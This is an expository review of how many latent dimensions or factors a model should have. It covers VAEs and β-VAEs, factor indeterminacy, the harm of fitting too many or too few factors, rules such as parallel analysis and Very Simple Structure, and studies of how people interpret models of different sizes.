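| β | Direction with variance 4 | Direction with variance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain 1.50, cost 0.69: active | Gain 0.25, cost 0.20: active |
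| 2 | Gain 1.00, cost 0.69: active | Passive |
| 5 | Passive | Passive |

With β = 2, encoding the weaker direction as before would still improve reconstruction by 0.25, but the weighted KL penalty for doing so would rise to 0.41. With β = 5, every latent dimension collapses to the prior.

The inequality doesn't depend on K. Once the model has a dimension for every direction that passes the test, further dimensions have nothing worth encoding. Bonheme shows that the best solution for a linear VAE with a diagonal encoder covariance never has two dimensions sharing a direction.

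An experiment in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* suggests that models with nonlinear decoders also start by encoding the factors that improve reconstruction most. The researchers passed the five true factors of dSprites to a decoder through noisy channels and slowly raised the total information allowed from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position. It added size at about 6 nats, and shape and orientation later. Position comes first because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place gets a very poor reconstruction score. The model was given the true factors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a VAE would separate them.

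The order in which a variational autoencoder encodes factors depends on how much they change the pixels, but a person might care more about a factor that changes few of them. If the model doesn't encode that factor because the improvement in reconstruction is too small to offset the KL penalty, adding latent dimensions (a larger K) won't help, but reducing β, the weight on that penalty, might.

### How many dimensions stay active

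Images of a spot that differ only in the spot's position may have thousands of pixels, but two numbers are enough to specify each image. In that sense the data have two dimensions. In *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Zheng, He and colleagues prove that a VAE's best solution has exactly as many active dimensions as the data have, provided that K is at least that large. The theorem assumes a smooth decoder and normal noise whose variance σ² the model also learns.

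As the fit improves, σ² shrinks towards zero. With too few active dimensions, some reconstruction error remains, and dividing it by 2σ² makes the loss very large. But each active dimension adds roughly ½ ln(1/σ²) to the divergence, so an unnecessary one adds a growing amount to the loss with no comparable gain.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on artificial data with six true dimensions. In a VAE with K = 20, the encoder's variance was below 0.015 for six dimensions and 1.0000 for the other fourteen. Nobody knows the true number for real images, but we can check whether the number of active dimensions stops rising as K grows. The table gives these counts for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

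| Data set | Active with K = 5 | Active with K = 16 | Active with K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Training doesn't always find the best solution. On artificial data with ten true dimensions, the VAE found all ten when σ² started very close to zero, but only three when the logarithm of σ² started at 10, and one when it started at 20. When the initial noise is high, the penalty for using any dimension at first outweighs the benefit, and training can get stuck in that state. The number of dimensions found also depends on the objective, which is probably why Lang and colleagues found only seven informative dimensions on the same digits.

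The theorem concerns only the number of active dimensions, so a VAE with the right number could still mix the true factors in each one.

### Two factors in four dimensions

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* gives an example of surplus dimensions that stay active. The images showed a blurry white spot on a black background and differed only in the spot's horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

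Latent traversals of the β-VAE were easy to interpret because a small step along either dimension moved the spot a little. Small steps in the plain VAE usually did the same, but at some points the spot jumped or the decoder drew two spots. A reader would have to name four dimensions instead of two, and no simple name would fit any of them along its whole length.

By the theorem, the best solution for such data has two active dimensions, so the plain VAE either didn't reach that solution or didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Training therefore may not switch off every unneeded dimension, although it did here with the larger penalty.

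### Choosing K

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, recommend setting K, the number of latent dimensions, well above the number of true factors. They trained six kinds of autoencoder on five image data sets, using K = 10 and three random seeds for each. The table compares the plain VAE with a β-VAE (β = 4). It shows DCI disentanglement scores for every data set except MPI3D, for which it shows MIG because DCI was often not finite.

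| Data set | True factors | Plain VAE | β-VAE | Active dimensions in β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 0.100 | 0.305 | 10 |
| SmallNORB | 5 | 0.268 | 0.223 | 7 |
| 3D Shapes | 6 | 0.669 | 0.805 | 10 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 8 |
| CelebA | 10 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 10 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the β-VAE helps when the data have 5 or 6 factors and hurts when they have 7 to 10. They attribute this to a capacity bottleneck, in which the heavier penalty switches off some of the ten latent dimensions. This does no harm with only five factors, but with seven or more, too few dimensions remain and some have to mix factors. They recommend providing many more dimensions than factors, or using a method such as FactorVAE, which they argue doesn't switch dimensions off.

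The table doesn't support this explanation very well. SmallNORB has only five factors, but the β-VAE did worse on it by DCI, though its MIG rose slightly. On MPI3D, the β-VAE kept eight active dimensions for seven factors, so it hadn't run out of dimensions. On CelebA, it kept all ten and still scored slightly lower. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and its "factors" are ten labelled attributes, such as having a beard. Many of these attributes are correlated, which alone could explain why a penalty that favours independent factors didn't help.

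The activity counts are also doubtful. Roy and colleagues count a dimension as active if changing it alters the output by more than a cut-off, which is the same for all data sets. But a typical dimension of the plain VAE affected the output almost seven times as much on 3D Shapes as on SmallNORB. On dSprites, all ten dimensions counted as active, although a plot of their divergences shows some close to zero.

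Even if the β-VAE switched off factors it needed, a larger K might not restore them. In the linear model, a direction that fails the test with ten dimensions also fails with fifty, and the remedy is a smaller β. Roy and colleagues expect that 20 or 50 dimensions would have been enough for the β-VAE, but they didn't test this. FactorVAE did no better on MPI3D, where its MIG of 0.079 was slightly below the plain VAE's.

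By contrast, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, recommend matching K to the number of factors. They use VAEs to look for misleading patterns in data, such as a patient's position in an X-ray revealing whether they have COVID-19. They argue that too many dimensions leave some uninformative, while too few force several factors into one dimension. Since the number of factors is rarely known, they start with K = 32 and β = 1 and reduce K if some dimensions are uninformative. They then raise β as far as possible without switching off any dimensions.

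This procedure kept all 32 dimensions for five of Müller and colleagues' six data sets, including one of coloured digits, and reduced K to ten for the other. All 32 dimensions may carry information about the coloured digits without matching 32 separate factors. Müller and colleagues didn't test whether matching the number of dimensions to the number of factors improves disentanglement.

Setting K to the number of factors makes sense when the analyst knows that number and the penalty is too weak to switch off extra dimensions, as in the plain VAE with the moving spot. When the number is unknown, a large K is safer because training can leave extra dimensions unused but can't add missing ones, provided that the analyst checks which dimensions are active. Müller and colleagues similarly start with a large K and then remove what the model doesn't need.

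### Tables of data and repeated training

Most of this evidence comes from images, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Lang and colleagues argue that the columns of a table usually overlap less, so a penalty that works for images may switch off dimensions that carry real signal. Their model, bfVAE, penalises total divergence above or below a target C, which discourages encoding too little as well as too much. It also includes FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation. They used β = 30 for the digits, but between 0.05 and 0.7 for four of their five tabular data sets.

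They simulated one of these with 100 variables and six true factors, and trained each model on it ten times. The table shows the largest number of informative dimensions in any run, Kim and Mnih's disentanglement score, and the reconstruction error on new data.

| Model | Informative dimensions | Disentanglement | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 6 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Plain VAE (β = 1) | 6 | 0.99 | 1.35 |
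| β-VAE with β = 0.05 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

All three models had the same K. The model with the very small β used three more dimensions than the plain VAE, fitted better and separated the factors worse, as the common view of a trade-off between fit and separation would predict. We can't attribute the whole drop in separation to the three extra dimensions, because a small β also weakens the pressure that keeps factors apart. But bfVAE fitted best with only six active dimensions, so a better fit didn't require more of them here.

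On real data, the informative dimensions were fairly easy to describe. Lang and colleagues trained bfVAE with six latent dimensions on a table of white wine data. One dimension affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, another affected chlorides, and a third affected volatile acidity. A fourth affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and sulphur dioxide. They describe the other two as uninformative, but report five informative dimensions in their summary of results. That figure is the maximum over ten runs, so a fifth dimension may have been informative in only some runs.

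Dimension 1 in one run may be dimension 3 in another, so Lang and colleagues have to match dimensions before they can combine runs. They run latent traversals on each dimension and record how much every observed variable changes, which gives the dimension a profile. Within each run, they sort the dimensions into two groups by divergence and treat the group with the higher average divergence as informative. The run with the largest number of informative dimensions becomes the reference. For every other run, they find the informative dimension whose profile correlates most strongly with that of an informative dimension in the reference. They match the two, set them aside and repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. They then average the matched profiles.

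Averaging across runs makes the result less dependent on a single random seed, but the method has weaknesses. It pairs leftover dimensions at random, so a factor that appears in only a few runs gets averaged with unrelated ones. It also matches dimensions one to one, so it can't represent a factor that takes up one dimension in one run and two in another. And because it always divides the dimensions into two groups, it labels some as informative even if all of them have collapsed. This may be why a β-VAE on the digits had 14 "informative" dimensions even though its reconstruction was by far the worst.

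### What a larger K costs the reader

Extra dimensions that stay passive add little to the work of interpreting a model. When Zheng and colleagues doubled K from 16 to 32 on the digits, the number of pairs of dimensions rose from 120 to 496, but the number of active dimensions rose only from 12 to 13, and the pairs among them from 66 to 78. A reader can recognise passive dimensions from their divergence or from a latent traversal. When Lang and colleagues varied an uninformative dimension of a model of faces, the face didn't change.

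Passive dimensions can still mislead someone who analyses the encoder's means without checking the divergences. Bonheme found that the means of passive dimensions, though close to zero, often correlate with those of other dimensions. This helps explain why Locatello and colleagues saw the total correlation of the means rise under stronger penalties while that of the sampled values fell. The noise in the sampled values hides the correlations, and the two total correlations became more similar once Bonheme removed the passive dimensions. Bonheme also describes mixed dimensions, which are active for some observations and passive for others, so a name for one of these would apply to only part of the data.

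Most of the harm comes from surplus dimensions that stay active, like those that split the position of the spot. Anyone interpreting the model has to name each one and compare it with the other active dimensions, and it may have no consistent meaning. Raising K allows more dimensions to stay active, but how many do also depends on the penalty, the noise variance and the course of training.

Someone with a narrow question may not need to inspect every active dimension. Müller and colleagues ranked dimensions by how strongly they were related to the label a classifier was meant to predict. In all six data sets, a dimension capturing the misleading pattern ranked in the top three, even when the model had 32 dimensions.

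## What goes wrong when a model has too many factors, or too few?

A VAE can leave surplus dimensions unused, but factor analysis has no such mechanism. An analyst who asks for eight factors gets eight columns of loadings and has to name each one. Asking for too many can produce factors that reflect chance, and asking for too few can merge distinct factors. But a larger K has a drawback even when it is the correct number of factors.

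### Known loadings, uncertain factor values

Even if we know the right number of factors, the exact loadings and the right rotation, we can't work out a student's factor values exactly. The model explains each student's D marks with K factor values and D noise values, so it has more unknowns than measurements. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, by Carel Peeters, examines this problem, which psychologists call factor indeterminacy. The problem came up soon after Spearman published a book on general intelligence in 1927, when a reviewer pointed out that more than one set of values could serve as the general factor.

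The best we can do is estimate. Let $\hat z_k$ be the weighted sum of the measurements that correlates most strongly with factor k, and let r² be the square of that correlation. The data then determine a share r² of the factor's variance and leave the rest, 1 − r², open. We can fill the open part with random numbers s that have nothing to do with the data, in two opposite ways:

$$z_k' = \hat z_k + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,s, \qquad z_k'' = \hat z_k - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,s.$$

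Both versions have variance 1, as the model requires. If we adjust the noise values to match, both also reproduce every measurement exactly, with the same loadings. The correlation between them is r² − (1 − r²), or 2r² − 1. Louis Guttman introduced this number in 1955 as an index of indeterminacy, and it is the lowest correlation that two valid versions of a factor can have. When r² is 0.5, this minimum is zero, so two people could compute uncorrelated values for the same factor, and the data could not show that either was wrong.

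For example, suppose 24 variables depend on K uncorrelated factors. Each factor affects its own group of q = 24/K variables, always with a loading of 0.6, so any two variables in a group have a correlation of 0.36. The best estimate of a factor is then proportional to the average of its group, and

$$r^2 = \frac{0.36\,q}{1 + 0.36\,(q-1)}.$$

The last column of the table gives the share of people whose estimate and true value fall on opposite sides of the average, assuming the factors are normally distributed.

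| K | Variables per factor | r² | Lowest correlation between two versions | People on the wrong side of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 12% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 16% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 21% |

With eight factors, the part of a person's factor value that the data don't determine has a standard deviation of 0.61. Someone whose estimate is 0.5 could easily have a value of 1.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other. Anyone who interprets a factor from its top-ranked observations will therefore include some that don't belong there. The loadings are the same in both versions, so a name that only summarises them is safe, but applying that name to a particular person is riskier.

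Statisticians disagree about how serious indeterminacy is. In the 1980s David Bartholomew argued that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unknown quantity, and that analysts deal with it by reporting the posterior distribution. Peeters agrees that they should report it but denies that this solves the problem, because the estimates don't have the properties the model assumes factors have. With eight factors, for instance, the estimates' variance is 0.63 instead of 1. Peeters also argues that loadings can't determine what a factor means if they are compatible with very different orderings of the same people.

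If each person has one true but unknown value on each factor, Guttman's bound overstates the uncertainty. The relevant figure is then r, the correlation between the estimated and true values, which is still 0.79 with eight factors. But both r and the bound fall as K rises, so by either measure, spreading a fixed set of variables over more factors makes each factor's values less certain.

Ward's *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* shows that for a single factor with equal loadings, r² is the reliability of the whole test, which test designers already use to decide how many questions to include. If a test has only two questions and their correlation is one third, its reliability is 0.5 and Guttman's bound is zero. Ward recommends at least six to eight questions per scale, so a questionnaire with 24 questions could support only three or four factors.

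### What more variables change

In the table, r² fell because there were fewer variables per factor. If we had added variables to keep 12 per factor, r² would have stayed at 0.87. Peeters proves that r² approaches 1 for every factor as the number of variables grows without limit. The proof requires that K stays finite, that each factor affects a fixed share of the variables, and that the effects don't shrink towards zero relative to the noise.

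The loadings can be small as long as there are many of them. Suppose 50 factors each affect a different 400 of 20,000 genes, with loadings of 0.3. Then r² is 0.98 and Guttman's bound is 0.95. Indeterminacy is therefore a good reason to keep K small for a questionnaire, but a weak one for gene activity or photographs. Peeters suggests that the factor model may not suit traditional surveys, where people have used it most, and recommends it for data with very many variables.

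Having many variables doesn't improve the estimate of a factor that affects only a few of them, though. A factor with loadings of 0.6 on three genes out of 20,000 has an r² of 0.63, the same as a factor with those loadings on three questions out of 24. Analysts who keep raising K tend to reach such narrow factors, because the broad ones account for more of the variance and usually appear first.

Making factors easier to read can also make their values less certain. Many methods force small loadings to zero so that each factor has a short list of variables. Peeters points out that this discards signal and makes the factors less determinate. Suppose a factor has loadings of 0.6 on 20 variables and 0.2 on another 1,000. The 20 strong variables alone give an r² of 0.92, and all 1,020 give 0.98. About four fifths of the precision comes from the weak variables, although anyone naming the factor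 would look at the strong ones. Peeters prefers to keep all the loadings and rotate them towards simple structure, which makes the pattern easier to see.

### Collapse as the extreme case

When r² is zero, a factor's posterior equals its prior for every observation, as it does when a VAE dimension undergoes posterior collapse. Peeters concludes that collapse is a general property of generative models and shouldn't be blamed only on the approximations and optimisation methods used to train VAEs.

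The argument is strongest for models with several layers of factors, in which a few higher factors generate the lower ones. Suppose two higher factors each affect four of the eight factors from the table, with loadings of 0.6, and each of those eight is behind three variables. If we knew the values of the eight factors exactly, r² for a higher factor would be 0.69. But we only have the 24 variables, and from those it is 0.54, with a Guttman bound of 0.08. For another layer on top, r² would be lower still. Peeters therefore suggests using one generative layer, next to the data, and building any further layers as ordinary functions of its output.

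This explains why some dimensions carry no information even under ideal training, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, changing only the noise variance at the start of training changed how many dimensions a VAE used, although the data were equally informative.

### Fitting the wrong number

Researchers study what happens when K is wrong by simulating data from a known number of factors and then fitting more or fewer. Fava's 1990 doctoral dissertation, *The Misspecification of Components and Factors*, did this with both factor analysis and principal component analysis. The simulations used loadings of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, between 75 and 450 observations, and 4, 6 or 12 variables per factor.

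Both kinds of error made the solutions worse, but extracting too few factors did more damage than extracting too many. With loadings of 0.6 or 0.8, the solutions lost little information even when Fava extracted as many surplus factors as the design allowed. Leaving out a single factor did a lot of damage, and each further omission added to it. Strong loadings, large samples and many variables per factor helped keep the solution stable when K was too high, but none reliably helped when K was too low.

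Fava also found that factor analysis and principal component analysis gave similar results when K was right or too high, and different results when K was too low. An analyst can therefore compare the two methods as a quick check. If the results differ, the model may have too few factors, but similar results don't rule out too many.

De Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*, ran simulations that help explain why fitting too few factors does more damage than fitting too many. Most of their data sets had 18 variables and three factors, with six variables for each factor. In one version, the factors had correlations of 0.5 with each other, and the loadings alternated between 0.8 and 0.4. De Winter and Dodou measured the correlation between the estimated and true loadings. When they fitted five factors instead of three to 50,000 observations,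 this correlation was above 0.99. When they fitted only one, it was about 0.23, which they considered too low to be meaningful.

A single factor fails here because it has to account for correlations among all 18 variables, so it has sizeable loadings on all of them, whereas each true factor affects only six. An analyst would probably find this factor easy to name. If the variables were school marks, it would look like general ability, which would be a fair description of what the three abilities have in common. But it would match none of the three, and its loadings would not reveal that they exist.

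Omitting factors does less harm to the remaining ones if the factors are uncorrelated. De Winter and Dodou also fitted one factor to data from three uncorrelated factors of unequal strength. With 50,000 observations, the fitted factor matched the strongest of the three almost perfectly. This score understates the harm of under-extraction because it covers only the factor the model kept. An analyst would interpret that factor correctly but learn nothing about the other two.

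In a very large sample, a surplus factor's loadings stay small because there are no correlations left for it to explain. In a small sample, it can fit chance correlations. De Winter and Dodou repeated the simulations with 50 observations and counted improper solutions, in which the factors account for more than 100% of some variable's variance. With their standard data, this happened in less than 2% of samples when they fitted the correct three factors, 9% when they fitted four and 26% when they fitted five. They excluded improper solutions before scoring the loadings, so the scores for over-extraction are somewhat too favourable.

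Ward describes how analysts add factors to improve the fit and end up with some that rest on only a few variables, a problem that is easier to miss than an improper solution. The formula for r² implies that the values of such factors are uncertain even if the factors are real. If the factors arose by chance, they won't appear in a new sample.

A surplus factor can also split a real one. Suppose a model splits a factor behind 12 variables into two factors with six variables each. The averages of the two sets of variables would correlate at 0.77, so an analyst who compared them would suspect that they measure the same thing. Varimax rotation can hide this because it keeps the factors uncorrelated. To see the correlation, the analyst has to compute the averages separately or use an oblique rotation.

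Raising K can also change the factors an analyst has already named. In unrotated principal component analysis, adding a third component leaves the first two unchanged. De Winter and Dodou note that in factor analysis, changing K changes all the loadings, because the program fits them together. Rotation has the same effect in either method. An analyst who moves from four factors to five may therefore have to name all five factors, not just the new one.

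These studies measure damage to the loadings, not the work of naming and comparing surplus factors. But an analyst can usually recognise a weak or duplicate factor and refit the model without it. A merged factor has no such visible sign, so when in doubt, starting with too many factors is safer than starting with too few.

### Is there a right number?

The true K is known in simulations, but Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) argue in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that real data rarely have one. Countless small influences affect how people answer a questionnaire, and some psychologists have concluded that the real number of factors is larger than the number of variables, or infinite. Preacher and colleagues suggest asking instead which K best serves a stated purpose.

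They divide a model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the misfit that would remain if we could fit the model to the whole population, and it falls as K rises. Estimation error comes from having only a sample. It rises with K, because the same data have to determine more loadings, and it falls as the sample grows. This leads to two different goals:

- For the K closest to the truth, we look only at approximation error. We want a model that fits well, fits much better than one with K − 1 factors, and fits almost as well as one with K + 1.
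- For the K that replicates best, we want the lowest total error on new data from the same population.

In a small sample, the best number of factors can be lower for the second goal than for the first. In a very large sample, estimation error almost disappears and the two numbers converge.

Many analysts choose the number of factors, K, by testing the model on data held out from fitting. This estimates the total error, so it protects against factors that reflect chance, but not against real but trivial factors, which become more numerous as the data grow.

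We can work out roughly how trivial a factor can be and still improve held-out prediction. With 24 variables, going from four factors to five adds 20 free parameters (24 new loadings minus 4 new angles of rotation). By a standard approximation, each free parameter lowers the held-out log-probability by 1/(2N) per person, where N is the number of people in the sample, so the 20 parameters together lower it by about 10/N. If the fifth factor only accounts for a leftover correlation ρ between two questions, that raises the log-probability by −½ ln(1 − ρ²) per person. We can then solve for the value of ρ at which the two amounts are equal.

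| People in the sample | Smallest leftover correlation that justifies a fifth factor |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |

Two questions could easily have a leftover correlation of 0.05 because they share an unusual word. Adding a factor for this would not improve held-out fit with 100 people, but it would with 10,000. The factor would replicate, but its column in the table would only describe a quirk of wording. Some of the factors that Taeb and Chandrasekaran found in stock returns by held-out prediction may be equally trivial, though the ones they couldn't explain may instead have depended on variables missing from their list.

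### Comparing the data with random data

Most rules for choosing K start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of the principal components. Each variable is standardized to variance 1, so the eigenvalues add up to D and average 1. In 1960, Henry Kaiser proposed keeping one factor for each eigenvalue above 1, reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single variable does.

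This rule keeps too many factors because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. If 24 variables are unrelated, the largest eigenvalue is still about 2 in a sample of 100 people and about 1.5 in a sample of 400. The rule has stayed popular, and a teaching page from East Carolina University suggests that researchers may use it just because it is the default in SPSS, a widely used statistics program.

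Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, corrects for chance. The analyst generates many sets of random data with unrelated variables, each with the same number of variables and observations as the real data, and computes the eigenvalues of each set. The average largest eigenvalue of the random sets is the threshold for the largest real one, the average second largest is the threshold for the second, and so on. The analyst keeps factors until a real eigenvalue falls below its threshold. Some versions use a stricter threshold, such as the value that only 5% of random sets exceed.

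In 1986, Zwick and Velicer compared five rules for choosing K on data simulated under 96 combinations of conditions. Parallel analysis was one of the two most accurate, while Kaiser's rule tended to keep far too many components. In more recent simulations, Haslbeck and van Bork found that parallel analysis was still among the best, though choosing K by prediction error on new data did slightly better. Simulated data often have a fixed number of clear factors and no trivial ones, which suits the prediction-error method better than a large real data set would.

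Parallel analysis can miss narrow factors. In the example with 24 variables, a factor behind 12 of them has an eigenvalue of 4.96, far above what chance would produce. A factor behind three variables has an eigenvalue of only 1.72 before sampling error, which is hard to tell from chance with 100 people. The number of factors the rule finds therefore depends on the sample size. The rule also tests only whether a factor exists, not whether anyone can interpret the result.

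### Scoring the table that people actually read

Revelle and Rocklin (1979) argue in *Very Simple Structure* that if analysts keep adding factors for as long as they make sense, the number of factors depends more on the analyst than on the data. They add that researchers have carefully interpreted factors and then discovered that the variables had the wrong labels, or that they had analysed the wrong data set.

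Their alternative starts from how people read a table of loadings. In the school data, an analyst who calls factor 1 "mathematics" is ignoring its loading of 0.35 on English. Revelle and Rocklin's method makes this simplification explicit and measures how much it distorts the data. For each value of K, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Fit K factors and rotate them, for example with varimax.
2. In each row of the table, keep the largest loading and replace the others with zero.
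3. Use the simplified table to predict the correlations between variables.
4. Compute the score, which is 1 minus the mean squared error of these predictions divided by the mean squared correlation in the data.

The best K is the one with the highest score. Analysts who think each variable depends on two factors can instead keep the two largest loadings in each row. The means also include a correction for the number of free parameters.

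Unlike ordinary fit, this score can get worse when K rises. The table shows scores for an example in which 24 variables depend on four uncorrelated factors, six variables per factor, with loadings of 0.6. The 60 pairs of variables that share a factor have a correlation of 0.36, and all other pairs have a correlation of zero. The scores are calculated without the correction for free parameters and on the assumption that a fifth factor would take over three of another factor's six variables.

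| K | Effect on the groups | Correlations of 0.36 predicted, out of 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One group has no factor | 45 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Each group has its own factor | 60 | 1.00 |
| 5 | One group is split in half | 51 | 0.85 |

With five factors, the simplified table implies that the two halves of the split group are unrelated, so it gets nine correlations wrong. The full table could still predict those correlations from its smaller loadings, but someone reading only the large loadings would miss them. The score therefore penalises factor splitting, whereas ordinary fit does not.

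Revelle and Rocklin tested the method on 32 simulated questionnaires with 24 questions each, between one and four factors, and 50 to 400 people. It found the correct number of factors in 30 cases. A standard significance test of the model's fit was right in 25, and Kaiser's rule in only one. When the other rules were wrong, they kept too many factors. The method failed twice, both times with only 50 people, and both times it chose too few factors. In Fava's simulations, choosing too few is the more harmful error. The simulated questionnaires also favoured the method, because every question depended on exactly one factor.

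Like Thurstone's simple structure, the method suits data without a general factor. It can also give different scores to two rotations that fit the data equally well. This is reasonable for a measure of readability, but it means that the best K can change with the method of rotation. A high score shows only that a short description of the table is accurate, not that the factors have meanings.

Revelle and Rocklin turned to evidence from outside the questionnaire. They analysed Hans Eysenck's scale of introversion and extraversion. Eysenck accepted that it had two parts but thought it more useful to treat it as one factor. Kaiser's rule suggested nine factors, the significance test suggested three, and a rule based on random data suggested at least eight. Very Simple Structure gave two, made up of questions about sociability and impulsivity. In separate experiments, Revelle and other colleagues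 had found that sociability and impulsivity were related in very different ways to the effects of caffeine and the time of day, a difference that a single extraversion factor would have hidden.

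## What have studies with people found as the number of factors rises?

The Very Simple Structure score assumes that people look only at the largest loading in each row. Researchers have seldom tested such assumptions by observing how people use models of different sizes. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) did so in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, using neural models with five and ten latent dimensions. Studies of topic models have included models with up to 150 topics.

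### Rebuilding an image with sliders

In Ross and colleagues' task, a person sees two images that the same decoder produced from different factor values. The person tries to make the first image match the second by moving sliders, one for each latent dimension, and the image changes immediately. The screen shows how closely the two images match, and anyone who gets stuck can skip the question after a set time.

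The idea is that people who know what each slider does can set them one after another, while everyone else has to search. Ross and colleagues recorded the share of questions people completed and how difficult they rated the task on a scale from 1 to 7. They also measured the error area, which is the squared difference between the two images added up over the time a person works on a question, so it is smaller for people who get close quickly.

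They first tried the task on two data sets with known factors. One was dSprites, and the other contained curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave, with five factors: slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each data set, 15 crowdworkers used three models with five dimensions. One was a VAE, and another was a plain autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs data without the VAE's divergence penalty. In the third, the sliders controlled the true factors.

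| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Questions completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

The models ranked in the same order by completion rate as by disentanglement score, which supports using the task to measure understanding. People failed a quarter of the dSprites questions even with the true factors, so a completion rate well below 100% doesn't mean that the sliders lack a clear meaning.

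Other crowdworkers did a task closer to how people usually interpret a VAE. They looked at latent traversals, or at examples with low, medium and high values of one dimension, and then judged which of the three levels a new image had. The results did not reliably distinguish the models. When people judged the curves from examples, they were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors.

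Volunteers who thought aloud during the task said they matched pictures without working out what the dimension meant. Correct answers about a latent traversal are therefore weak evidence that someone understands the dimension. Some true factors were also hard to judge from still pictures. For example, a sine wave looks the same after a full turn of its phase, so the lowest and highest values of phase are almost indistinguishable.

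### Five dimensions against ten

Ross and colleagues then tested models of the MNIST handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown. The analysis included 105 crowdworkers, 15 for each of seven models, and each person tried seven questions with one model. With five dimensions, people completed 38% of the questions for the plain autoencoder, 40% for the VAE and 62% for a β-TCVAE. They did best, at 73%, with a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. This model receives the digit labels during training, and people used separate buttons to choose the digit, so the sliders only needed to describe writing style.

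The crowdworkers used ten-dimensional versions of only two models.

| Measure | Plain autoencoder, 5 | Plain autoencoder, 10 | Semi-supervised, 5 | Semi-supervised, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reconstruction error | 15.5 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Average share of questions completed | 38% | 35% | 73% | 71% |
| Median number completed, out of 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Error area, in thousands | 15.7 | 47.8 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
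| Difficulty (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

As commonly expected, doubling the plain autoencoder's dimensions halved its reconstruction error but tripled the error area. The semi-supervised model changed much less, and its median completion rate rose.

With 15 people per model, most of these differences could be due to chance. Only the plain autoencoder's rise in error area came close to significance. Its p-value was 0.002, above the threshold of 0.00011 that Ross and colleagues set to correct for running 435 tests.

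Uneven dropout also affects the comparison. Ross and colleagues kept only people who had completed at least one of the seven questions. They kept 42% of participants for the ten-dimensional autoencoder, the lowest share for any model, and 88% for the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model, the highest. If we count the people they excluded as completing no questions, the completion rate for the ten-dimensional autoencoder falls from 35% to about 15%. The same correction puts the rate for the five-dimensional autoencoder between 16% and 33%, so the true drop from five to ten dimensions may be much larger than the three points in the table. For the semi-supervised model, that drop would be about two points at most. The correction is crude because some of the excluded people had only overlooked the buttons for choosing a digit.

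The error area may also exaggerate the effect of extra dimensions on understanding. People who couldn't make sense of a model tended to move one slider until the agreement stopped improving, then go on to the next. One volunteer found this so easy that they could have held a conversation at the same time. Going through ten sliders this way takes about twice as long as going through five, so the error area can grow even if people understood neither model.

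Ross and colleagues also asked ten computer science students to think aloud while using the digit models, five with five-dimensional models and five with ten-dimensional ones. The students rated the statement "I understood what many of the dimensions meant" from 1 to 5. For the semi-supervised model, the average was 3.6 with five dimensions and 2.4 with ten. The standard deviation of 0.5 implies that the first group gave three 4s and two 3s, and the second gave two 3s and three 2s. The drop is consistent, but it comes from comparing two different groups of five people.

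The students could also write a label next to each slider. With five dimensions, only about one in five could label any slider of the plain autoencoder. For the semi-supervised model, most labels for one slider referred to rotation or skew, and four students recognised that the buttons chose the digit. Students wrote plenty of labels for the β-TCVAE's sliders but agreed less on them. The labels for one slider were "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0".

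Five students agreed that one slider of the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model controlled thickness. But three or four of its other sliders got labels like "nothing" and "ignore" because they hardly changed the image. The larger model therefore had only six or seven working sliders, compared with five in the smaller one, which explains why its reconstruction barely improved. The ineffective sliders may also explain part of the drop in self-rated understanding, since it is hard to interpret a slider that has little visible effect.

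This experiment can't show how well people would understand ten active, well-separated dimensions. In the plain autoencoder, the extra dimensions improved the fit, but people had struggled with its sliders from the start. The semi-supervised model was easier to understand but barely used several of its extra dimensions.

### Would a hundred dimensions exceed working memory?

Ross and colleagues suggest that representations with 100 dimensions "may be inherently uninterpretable due to limits on working memory". They make an exception for models in which a person needs to consider only a few dimensions at once. They did not test either claim.

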